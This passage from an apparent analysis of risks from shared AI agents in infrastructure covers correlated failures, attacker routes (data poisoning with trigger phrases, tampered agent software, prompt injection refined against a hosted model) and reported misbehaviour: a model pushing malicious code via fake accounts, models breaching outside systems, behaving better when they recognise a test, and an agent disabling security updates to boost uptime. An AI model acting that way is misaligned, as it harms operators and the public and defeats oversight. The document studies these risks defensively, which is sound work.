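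FNN estimated that about 315,000 solar installations needed the change, at a total cost of €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 each. Technicians had to visit most of them. An ordinance of July 2012 allowed three years for the work, but pv magazine (2014) reported delays because so many grid companies, owners, installers and manufacturers had to take part. Engineers found a similar problem at low frequencies. According to BMWi, wind, biomass and other plants with a capacity of 27,000 megawatts would shut down at 49.5 hertz, when the grid was already short of power.

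A model provider could change a hosted model's behaviour much faster than technicians could visit 315,000 installations. But engineers could calculate the loss in advance because the 50.2 hertz rule was written down, whereas nobody can look up the conditions under which a language model will disconnect something.

### Data centres that left the grid together

Fixed rules still cause many systems to take the same action at once. On the morning of July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line out of service in Northern Virginia, and many data centres switched to their own backup power. Henry reports in *Large Load Risk* that demand on the grid suddenly fell by about 3,000 megawatts. PJM, which runs the regional grid, called it the largest such event in its history. Voltage and frequency swung widely, but PJM's operators acted quickly and there was no significant effect on reliability.

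A smaller event in 2024 is better understood. About 1,500 megawatts of data centre demand left the grid, and the American Public Power Association reports that customers' controls disconnected all of it. After a fault, a utility's equipment automatically switches the line back on to test whether the fault has cleared. If it hasn't, the voltage dips again. Power Magazine explains that the data centres' controls counted these dips and typically switched the sites to backup power after three within a minute. The sites then stayed on backup until someone reconnected them by hand. Most of the demand that stayed off the grid disconnected at the third dip. Both rules were sensible, but together they kept more than 1,200 megawatts off the grid for hours.

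### Language models trading in a simulated market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when many language-model agents act on the same information. The study simulated a market in one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were language models that saw the price and an estimate of the true value. The others, noise traders, bought and sold at random. Each round, the price rose if traders bought more than they sold and fell if they sold more.

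Ross and colleagues measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value. The error fell steadily as language models replaced noise traders. The models acted alike, but their agreement reduced the error because they were right.

The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30% too high. When only language models were trading, the tracking error rose to between five and seven times its level in a market of noise traders. The false commentary also reduced the share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction, from 100% with mixed, neutral commentary to 68% for a Gemini model and to 54% and 42% for two Claude models.

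The test was harsh because the commentary told agents to trade on the lower estimate. The experiment therefore partly measured whether they would follow planted instructions. Each market also used only one model at a time, so the results don't show whether a mix of models would have done better.

Ross and colleagues addressed that question indirectly in a separate test, in which seven models each responded to 64 market situations. They removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and value, then compared what was left. More capable models behaved more alike, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. The test measured how similarly the models behaved, and similar behaviour is not always a failure.

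This matters because similar behaviour does not average out. If each agent's unexplained behaviour has variance σ² and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of the average of N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so ρ was a little under 0.5. The average of 40 such agents would have a variance of about 0.0103, compared with 0.0005 if they were independent.

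The finding about providers is weak, however. Only about three of the 21 pairs among the seven models came from the same company, which is too few to detect a modest effect. Kim and colleagues compared far more models and found that two from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often. It is fair to conclude that buying from different providers doesn't guarantee different behaviour, but not that it makes no difference.

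### How far a market resembles a grid

Ross and colleagues leave open whether their results apply outside finance. The closest parallel with infrastructure is that many agents act on a shared system after reading the same information. For operators, the equivalent of the misleading commentary could be a false weather warning or a supplier's mistaken bulletin about a fault.

But the traders in the simulation all bought and sold the same asset, whereas agents at different water companies mostly work on separate pipes. Acting at the same time is dangerous only when operators share something limited, such as a backup route, a power line or a cloud region's spare machines.

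Market prices also discourage agents from all acting at once. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) simulated 100 German households on one local grid, half of them with electric cars that charge when power is cheapest. When charging had no effect on the price, all the cars charged in the same hours and the local peak rose by 260%, even after allowing for the extra electricity that cars use. When charging raised the price, as it would in a real market with millions of cars, the cars spread out their charging and the peak rose by only 5%.

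This protection is limited because the price depends on national demand and doesn't respond when unusually many cars in one neighbourhood overload its transformer. Hirth found that the peaks returned in such neighbourhoods. A backup power line or data route usually has no price that rises as it fills. It works normally up to its limit, then slows down or switches off. A market can also correct a bad price in the next round, but restoring power after a blackout may take hours.

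### Agents sharing a limited supply

Other experiments are closer to infrastructure, although they are very simple. In Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), three or four language-model agents decided each round, without communicating, whether to draw on a supply that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded the supply in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Four agents deciding by coin toss would overload a supply that serves two in 31.25% of rounds.

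The agents scored points for choosing correctly, not for protecting the supply, and the researchers did not control for every difference between the larger and smaller models. Still, the experiment illustrates why good reasoning can make things worse. Agents that reason alike from the same history tend to take the same action at once, which they would be less likely to do if they chose by coin toss.

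Using different models doesn't always solve this. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, ran a similar game with seven agents. A mixture of models that learned from experience almost eliminated overloads when the supply could serve more than about half of the agents, but it caused more overloads than identical agents choosing at random when the supply was scarcer. The models were far smaller than those an operator would probably use.

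Agents can also exhaust a supply gradually. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model each protected their own electricity supply and could draw on a shared reserve that refilled over time. They preserved the reserve as long as demand didn't exceed the fastest rate at which it could refill. When demand was 20% above that rate, their early requests averaged 1.21 times the refill rate, and within five to seven rounds the reserve had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest. This happened with GPT, Gemini and Grok models. A purely selfish agent that gave enough weight to later rounds would have preserved the reserve, so the agents were also harming themselves.

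### Ten agents and one backup route

Suppose twenty operators share two data routes, A and B. Ten operators use each route, each sending 10 gigabits a second, and each route can carry 150. A fault then halves route A's capacity to 75, which is less than the 100 it is carrying. Each of the ten agents on route A sees that its route is overloaded, that route B has 50 gigabits a second to spare, and that its operator needs only 10, so moving to route B is the right choice for each of them.

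| Agents that move | Load on A (limit 75) | Load on B (limit 150) | Overloaded route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | A |
| 3 | 70 | 130 | None |
| 5 | 50 | 150 | None |
| 6 | 40 | 160 | B |
| 10 | 0 | 200 | B |

The two routes can carry everyone's traffic, but only if three to five agents move. If all ten move, they overload route B and harm ten operators who had no problem before. Route A is then empty, so all twenty agents have a reason to switch to it, which would put 200 gigabits on a route that can carry 75. The traffic could swing back and forth until someone intervenes.

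If agents together overload a power line, they might not be able to try again, because protective equipment disconnects the line. Similarly, when a model provider fails, its customers can overload a rival by all switching to it.

A second model checking each agent's decision would not help here, because each move would be correct on its own and the second model would approve it. Agents with similar monitoring could all move within seconds, while engineers might avoid the problem by accident because one might notice the fault after four minutes, another might notice it after twenty, and a third might telephone the company that runs the route.

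### Random delays

One remedy is for each agent to wait a random time and then check again before acting. Suppose each of the ten agents waits up to ten minutes. Once three have moved, route A is no longer overloaded and the rest can stay. The remedy fails only if more than five move before the measurements show the improvement. The chance of this is about 1% if the measurements are 30 seconds old and about 95% if they are five minutes old. The maximum wait therefore has to be long compared with the age of the data.

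The drawback is that route A stays overloaded for nearly three minutes on average. That may be acceptable for a slow data route, but not for a fault that can damage equipment in seconds. Such faults need a fixed automatic response, such as the German inverters' gradual reduction in output.

Britain already requires random delays for electric car chargers. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (UK Government, 2021), chargers normally wait a random time of up to 600 seconds. They must also be able to wait up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable. If a million chargers drawing 7 kilowatts each started together, demand would jump by 7,000 megawatts. If their starts were spread over ten minutes, it would rise by about 700 megawatts a minute. The delay gives power stations time to respond but doesn't reduce the total demand, because all the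 cars still end up charging.

An ordinary program should choose the delay, because several copies of a model might pick similar "random" numbers. Mori and Johnson similarly recommend using language models for the reasoning and adding randomness when the system carries out the models' decisions.

### Rate limits

A rate limit restricts how many changes can happen in a given time. Limiting each agent separately would not have helped on the two routes, because each agent made only one change. The limit has to cover the shared resource. For example, the company that runs route B could accept one new operator a minute and stop when the route is nearly full.

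The same problem has already affected websites. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes small code-hosting sites that went down because so many AI companies were using crawlers, programs that download web pages, to collect training data from them. The combined traffic resembled a deliberate attack.

Coordination is easier inside one company. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) explains how Amazon's Kiro team uses a shared record so that ten agents that notice the same fault file one report with the responsible team instead of ten. Separate operators have no such record. One possible advantage of a shared model provider is that it might notice many agents proposing to use the same route and hold some back. But the provider would need to know the route's capacity, and operators would have to let it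 inspect and delay their repairs.

Rate limits can also do harm in an emergency, when many operators need to act at once. An operator would probably want an exception for actions that protect people or equipment, but it would have to be narrow enough that agents didn't use it for other actions.

### Limits on what one agent may change

Operators can also cap the size of each change. If each of the ten agents could move at most 40% of its traffic, all ten could act at once and both routes would stay within their limits, with 60 gigabits on A and 140 on B. A 60% cap would fail because route B would then carry 160 gigabits. The right cap depends on how many other agents use the route, which a single operator may not know, so the company that runs the route would have to set the cap, much as German grid rules set the behaviour of every inverter.

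Permissions limit agents more strictly. Somarouthu reports that the Kiro team's agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, and that 96.9% of its tool calls only read information. The agent can therefore do most of an investigation but cannot delete anything in those accounts, and an engineer decides what to do next.

AWS announced two further controls in December 2026. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS has previewed separate identities for agents. Kiro reportedly borrowed an engineer's permissions, which an agent with its own identity would not need to do. Wheatley's *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (2026) describes Greenlight, also in preview, which lets customers set rules for their agents and uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will follow them.

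A proof like that could be very useful for a rule such as "never delete a live database". But ten agents could each provably obey a rule against moving more than 60% of their own traffic and still overload route B together. To prevent that, someone would have to write a rule about the agents' combined effect and enforce it across all ten companies.

Requiring a person's approval has the same weakness, since ten engineers could each approve a move that is sensible on its own. The approval step does have the accidental benefit of staggering the actions, because engineers take different amounts of time to respond. An operator that switches its agent from review to autonomous mode loses this staggering and may need to add an artificial delay.

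## One compromised or misaligned model serving many operators

Operators usually notice an outage quickly because their agents stop. But if an attacker takes control of the supplier, the agents keep running with the same permissions, and the operators may notice nothing. The supplier is a single point of compromise, which is one target whose takeover gives an attacker influence over many operators. A shared model can also do harm in many networks without an attacker if its training gave it aims its makers did not intend.

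There seems to be no public record of anyone attacking infrastructure operators through their AI model provider. The evidence for this risk comes from an older attack on a software company, from break-ins that did not reach the models, and from experiments.

### SolarWinds

In 2020, thousands of organisations monitored their networks with Orion, a program made by SolarWinds. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, got into the systems on which SolarWinds built its software and added hidden code to Orion's updates. SolarWinds signed the updates without noticing the change, so customers' computers accepted them as genuine. About 18,000 customers installed the hidden code from March onwards.

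The attackers went on to break into only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, by the White House's count, or roughly 0.6% of those that had installed the code. Each extra victim would have given someone another chance to notice the attack. The security company FireEye found the code only in December, while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools.

Like a repair agent, Orion needed wide access to its customers' networks to do its job. A staged rollout would probably not have caught the hidden code, because Orion kept working normally, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers within minutes.

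The SolarWinds attackers wanted to spy, so they had reason to be patient and target few victims. An attacker who wanted to cut off power or phone service would have less reason to hold back, and would only need to stay hidden until the attack.

### Four ways in

An attacker could reach many operators' agents through the provider's systems, the model's training data, the agent software, or the text that agents read while they work. Agent software includes connectors, the programs that link an agent to a tool or data source, such as a ticket system.

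| Way in | Access the attacker needs | Operators within reach | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's systems | Control of the machines that store or run the model | Every customer of that model | The provider's monitoring and access records |
| Training data | A way to get documents into the data | Every customer of the resulting model, perhaps at several providers | A search of the data, or a test that happens to set off the hidden behaviour |
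| Agent software and connectors | A way to change the software before customers install it | Every operator that installs the changed version, whichever model it uses | A comparison with the maker's own code, or unusual commands |
| Hostile text | A way to write something an agent will read | Usually one, but many if their agents read the same source | The agent's record of what it read and did |

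### The provider's own systems

The harm an intruder at a model provider could do to operators depends on which systems the intruder reached. Business systems hold staff and customer records, while other systems hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. An intruder who copied the weights could study the model and learn what misleads it without the provider noticing. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a RAND study that identified 38 ways to attack a leading model's weights. The worst case for operators is an intruder who can change the model, or the instructions and filters around it, because the change would affect every customer's agents.

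Customers would struggle to notice a subtle change in a model. Even Anthropic took a month to begin correcting one of the accidental faults that made Claude's answers worse in 2025, though nobody was trying to hide it.

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents exploited flaws in business software Anthropic used. They found paths into sales, human resources and IT systems, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) lists meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages among the data they reached.

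Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which also exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached its source code, the model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Neither is a neutral judge, because a security startup benefits if the break-in looks impressive and a model provider benefits if it looks minor.

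If Anthropic's description is right, Cathedral could not have changed repairs at any operator. The intrusion still matters because attackers often work in stages. They can use a company's internal messages to impersonate its staff more convincingly, and its customers' contact details to decide whom to write to.

Access also came through another company's product. Fortune (2026) described a similar weakness in April, when a group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The group was reportedly using the model but not attacking anyone with it, and using a model is much easier than altering it. But an operator that relies on a provider's security also relies on the security of that provider's suppliers, and it could not name most of them.

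### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models partly on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. An attacker could publish documents designed to train a backdoor into a model, a technique called data poisoning. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents this takes. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage,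 then the trigger, then random gibberish.

With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally without it, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for that model would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

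The researchers chose gibberish, which is close to harmless, because it is easy to measure. In a smaller test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also tested a harmful behaviour by training finished models further so that a trigger made them answer dangerous requests they would otherwise refuse. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

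These results fall far short of showing that an attacker could sabotage a power grid. The models behind today's agents are almost certainly much larger than 13 billion parameters, and they go through a lot of later training that might weaken a backdoor. An attacker would have to get the documents past the provider's filters and teach the model a particular wrong repair, which is harder than teaching it to write nonsense. The trigger would also have to reach the agents.

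Even gibberish could cause an outage, though, because an agent that writes nonsense can't choose a command. If agents at forty operators all read a security bulletin containing the trigger, they could all stop working on the same morning.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor. A trigger of eight random letters is one of about 209 billion possibilities, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need more than six years to try them all. Buying from a second provider protects less against poisoning than against a break-in, because rival developers collect much of the same public text and the same poisoned documents could end up in both models.

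### Agent software and connectors

An attacker can also change the software around a model without changing the model itself. In July 2025, someone exploited a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, and added malicious instructions to the official product, which Amazon then distributed through a widely used marketplace. According to press accounts at the time, the instructions were to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that the tool had 964,000 installations and that only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running.

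The figure may overstate how many people received the altered version, since some would not have updated in time. But the attack followed the SolarWinds pattern on a smaller scale, with hidden instructions in a genuine product from its usual source. The attacker's typing error protected customers more than any safeguard did.

An attacker can also misuse an agent by compromising a component smaller than the model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes an invented company whose agent handles purchasing. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and can then use all the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

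The same would be true of a repair agent. Its log would show an authorised agent restarting a server, and nothing would look wrong unless an engineer asked why the server needed a restart. Tight limits on the agent's permissions help here because they still apply when someone else is directing it.

Changing the model in an agent's settings gives no protection here, because the altered software stays in place.

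### Hostile text

Agents read a lot of text that outsiders can write, including emails, web pages, support tickets and some error messages. A language model can't reliably separate the text it should examine from the instructions it should follow, so an attacker can sometimes direct an agent by putting instructions in text it reads. Security specialists call this prompt injection. It requires the least access of the four, since the attacker doesn't have to break into anything.

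A prompt injection attack normally reaches one operator at a time, but a shared model makes it easier to repeat. If an attacker sends forty operators a message that fools their agents 5% of the time, two agents will follow it on average. If all forty operators use the same hosted model, the attacker can open an account with the provider and revise the message until it works half the time, and then about twenty agents will follow it. If each operator used a different model, the attacker would have to repeat this testing for each one.

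The provider of a hosted model might notice an attacker rehearsing on it. Once the provider recognises a hostile message, it can block that message for every customer. Operators who each run their own copy of a published model lose both protections, and an attacker can practise on a private copy for as long as necessary.

### A model with unintended aims

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Training rewards a model for results, and the model may learn to get them in a way the developers did not want. The five countries' guidance gives the example of an agent that is meant to maximize a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they require restarts.

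Copies of a model at different operators would share such a flaw because they have the same weights. In the beta-factor model, the common-cause share for this kind of flaw would be close to 1, although the flaw might appear only under some operators' conditions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain circumstances. Context-dependent misalignment could go undetected in every test and then appear at, for example, twelve utilities that own a particular type of pump controller.

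Shared misalignment can do widespread harm even if no agent plans it. If agents at forty water companies each postponed updates to avoid restarts, all forty companies would be open to the same attack months later. Until then, the agents would appear to be doing well because uptime would be excellent.

A coordinated attack by the copies themselves would require much more. The model would need a goal that the attack would serve, and enough operators would have to let it act on important equipment. It would have to hide that goal during testing and daily work. The copies would also have to coordinate, although agents at different companies normally share no memory and can't exchange messages. They could perhaps do so by all responding to the same date or news event. In Mori and Johnson's experiment, agents often made the same choice without communicating, but they were playing a simple game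 and had nothing to conceal.

Wide use also creates more opportunities to detect a model's hidden aim. If each of forty copies has a 1% chance of revealing the aim in any given month, the chance that none does so in a year is 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or less than 1%. This assumes that the copies reveal it independently, which is doubtful for the most dangerous kind of model. If its copies behave consistently enough to act together everywhere, they might also all keep the aim hidden.

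### Misbehaviour in tests

Models have already taken potentially harmful actions against real organisations during tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it. This was a small attempted supply-chain attack, since everyone who later installed the project's software could have received the code if the developer had accepted it. The institute says no harm resulted.

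Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The answer matters to operators because gains from better training should carry over to a real control room, while gains that depend on recognising a test might not.

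Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems without permission. In each, the testers told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. These cases are weaker evidence of bad aims, since the model had been told that its targets weren't real. According to a critic's list in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic made that argument in a letter to Congress and later walked the letter back. In a similar incident, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

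Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. PBS reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the activity themselves. The search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of these records and Claude read them more closely, so the search could have missed a type of misbehaviour that Claude tends to overlook.

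### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes its own estimates of how likely misaligned models are to contribute to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models in the summer of 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". The company raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report.

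In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. The reviewers called Anthropic's document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

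Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and they say they changed none of their conclusions.

Their reason for agreeing is more worrying for operators than the rating is reassuring. The models' limited ability protects operators only temporarily, because providers keep releasing more capable models, which operators are likely to adopt. If safeguards were the main protection, they could improve along with the models.

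The rating also concerns catastrophes, a different danger from the one most operators face. An agent that quietly postponed updates at a dozen water companies might not count as a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that misalignment is less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use of a model than through Anthropic's internal use, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm from customers' use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also dealt with agents working inside the developers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Nobody seems to have published a comparable assessment of agents working for utilities or phone carriers.

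### Whether a large provider is safer

The main argument for accepting a single point of compromise is that a well-guarded supplier can find and fix problems better than its customers could, and recent incidents give this some support. No water company could search 481 million records for signs of misbehaviour. Anthropic says it cut off Cathedral's access within a day. If a provider finds a backdoor or an unwanted aim in a model, it can withdraw or retrain that model for all its customers at once.

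But money and specialists don't guarantee good security. In March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that Anthropic had left internal material in an unsecured data store. In August, Anthropic also disclosed that one of its safety filters had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

The value of a shared provider's faster response depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a large provider serving forty operators would detect a takeover in one day, while a small supplier with one customer would take 200 days. A takeover of the large provider would then cause 40 operator-days of exposure, compared with 200 for the small supplier. Against a spy, who needs time to look around, the large provider is the better choice unless attackers succeed against it much more often.

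The length of exposure hardly matters if an attacker wants to cause a blackout, because an agent can open a breaker or delete a configuration in seconds. An attacker who controls the shared provider could reach all forty operators before anyone detected the attack. Fixing the model afterwards would not undo the damage. After SolarWinds removed the hidden code from Orion, its customers still had to search their own networks for intruders who might have moved beyond Orion, which took many of them months.

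## Recovering when the repair tools depend on what has failed

How long an outage lasts often depends on whether the engineers' own tools still work. A dependence is circular when restoring a service requires something the service itself supplies. For example, a phone company has a circular dependence if it can reach its repair crews only over its own network.

An engineer who can see a fault and reach the faulty machine can often undo a bad change in minutes. If the repair tools depend on the system that failed, the engineer first has to find another way in, perhaps by driving to the site, and may have to diagnose the fault without the usual records. This can stretch an outage to a day or more. Two well-documented failures show how, although neither involved an AI agent.

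### Facebook, October 2021

Facebook (2021) traces its outage of October 4 to routine maintenance on its backbone, the network of fibre-optic cables that connects its data centres. A command meant to measure the backbone's capacity disconnected all of it. An auditing program should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through.

This set off a second failure. Facebook's smaller sites run the DNS servers that list its machines' addresses. Each site was programmed to stop advertising its DNS servers if it lost contact with the data centres, because that normally means the site has a bad connection. Like Germany's 50.2 hertz rule, this made sense for a single site but was disastrous when every site did it at once. When the backbone failed, all the sites lost contact and stopped advertising their DNS servers, so nobody could reach the servers even though they were still working.

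Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the network, and many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages needed DNS. Their out-of-band access, a separate connection for emergencies, was down too. The ISP Column (2021) quotes an employee who told NBC News that staff couldn't even use tools from other companies and that "everyone is just sort of standing around."

Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where the buildings are hard to enter and the routers are hard to alter even with physical access. The outage lasted about six hours and affected some 3 billion users, according to APNIC Labs' *Learning from Facebook's Mistakes*. Facebook considers the slower recovery worth it for better everyday security. A grid company might judge this differently, since six hours without electricity can endanger lives.

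Restarting was also risky, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes. Engineers had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which they deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. They had never practised losing the entire backbone, but they brought services back gradually without another widespread failure.

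### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers is one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies. Its mobile and wired networks shared one core, the central routers that carried all their traffic. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for the Canadian regulator, describes how that core failed.

At 4:43 a.m. on July 8, 2022, Rogers staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the network's core routers. The routers had no overload protection, and within 15 minutes the excess data had stopped them from handling traffic. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage lasted about 26 hours.

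The deletion happened in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. Rogers had first rated the upgrade high-risk, but its scoring algorithm lowered the rating to low because earlier phases had gone well. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or seek higher approval. An operator that lets an agent act alone after a few weeks of good recommendations relies on similar reasoning.

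Rogers staff needed about 14 hours, more than half of the outage, to find the cause. Engineers normally reach routers through a management network, but Rogers had built its own on the core that failed. Its operations centre had no backup link from another carrier. Staff couldn't read the failed routers' error logs, so technicians had to travel to the sites. Rogers had also made several changes that night, so it was harder to decide which one to undo.

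The staff couldn't easily talk to each other either, because they used Rogers phones and Rogers internet. Almost five hours into the outage, the company began sending SIM cards from competing carriers to its remote sites.

Many customers couldn't reach 9-1-1. Rogers' radio masts were still transmitting, so many phones stayed connected to its network, which couldn't complete the calls, and didn't switch to another carrier. Some calls got through on older 2G and 3G equipment, and some newer phones found another network by themselves. Customers could have forced a switch by removing their SIM cards, but Rogers didn't tell them this. Rogers took almost four hours to notify the companies that run the 9-1-1 networks. The public version of the review omits the number of successful emergency calls, and Rogers had no figures for failed calls from landlines.

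The outage also stopped Interac e-Transfer, a widely used way of sending money between Canadian bank accounts, and other electronic payments.

Rogers has since built a separate management network, added backup links from other carriers and given its incident teams a second way to communicate. The regulator, the CRTC, concluded in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that Rogers had addressed the cause of the outage.

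An AI agent might have connected the deleted filter with the crash much sooner than people did. But it would have needed the same error logs, and the failed core would have blocked its access too.

### AI and infrastructure depend on each other

Data centres need electricity, telecoms to reach their customers and, in many cases, water for cooling. The companies that supply these are starting to use AI, so "the dependencies run both ways", as Pendleton and colleagues put it. Xona Partners list configuration and troubleshooting among the maintenance tasks that carriers automate with AI.

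There is no public evidence that any grid, phone or water company needs a language model to restore service, so this is not yet a full circular dependence. It would become one if a company kept too few people who could restore service without the model.

Cloud companies may be the first to face an outage that also disables their repair agents. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent helps maintain Azure but also runs on it, so a serious Azure fault could stop the agent just when engineers wanted its help.

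An operator can look for such loops by listing what each repair tool needs, then what those things need, and so on. If the list leads back to the service under repair, at least one part of the loop must be able to start, or keep running, without the others.

### Black start

Power grids have always had this kind of circular dependency. Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any, and after a total blackout the grid can't supply it. Restarting a grid without outside power is called a black start, and it begins with a few stations, often hydroelectric, that can start by themselves.

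Spain and Portugal had to do this after 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, when voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected in a cascade. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the most severe blackout on the European power system in over 20 years. Ortiz Noval, in *Zero power on the grid. Now what?*, describes the recovery from the control centres of e-distribución, a company that delivers power to 10.6 million of the affected customers:

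1. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, asked certain hydroelectric stations to start without outside power.
2. It divided the grid into small "islands" that these stations could supply.
3. Distribution companies reconnected customers to each island, at first in steps of only 25 or 50 megawatts, so that demand didn't outgrow the island's generation.
4. As the islands became stable, Red Eléctrica joined them together and allowed larger steps.

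By 2 p.m., 1% of e-distribución's customers had power again, and by about 10 p.m. half of them did. The recovery in the south collapsed once and had to restart from zero. Power Peak Digest also reports unsuccessful black-start attempts, although eight islands were running in Spain by 3:30 p.m. Lines from France and Morocco helped, so the recovery was not purely a black start. Red Eléctrica had energised all its substations by 4 a.m. the next morning and restored 99.95% of demand by 7 a.m. (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

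People did most of this work. At e-distribución, almost 90 control-centre technicians and about 750 field staff carried out around 25,500 operations, and some had to visit substations that had lost their remote connections.

### A control room without its agent

Suppose a similar blackout hits a grid company that uses an AI agent to sort alarms and suggest which power lines to reconnect first. The control room has its own generator. The agent's model runs in a data centre in the same region, which the control room connects to over a rented data line.

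At first, everything works on backup power. The agent is at its most useful because alarms are arriving from hundreds of substations.

A few hours later, batteries along the rented line run out, and the control room loses the agent. *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) reports that in Spain, mobile data lasted about two hours and calls about four. Cloudflare found that Spanish internet traffic was down about 60% immediately and about 80% within five hours. Spain's air traffic controllers had much the same problem as this imaginary control room. ATC Network's *The restoration of the service that telecommunications operators provide to ENAIRE* reports that their centres had backup power but lost services from outside telecoms companies, and had to use other measures to keep flights moving.

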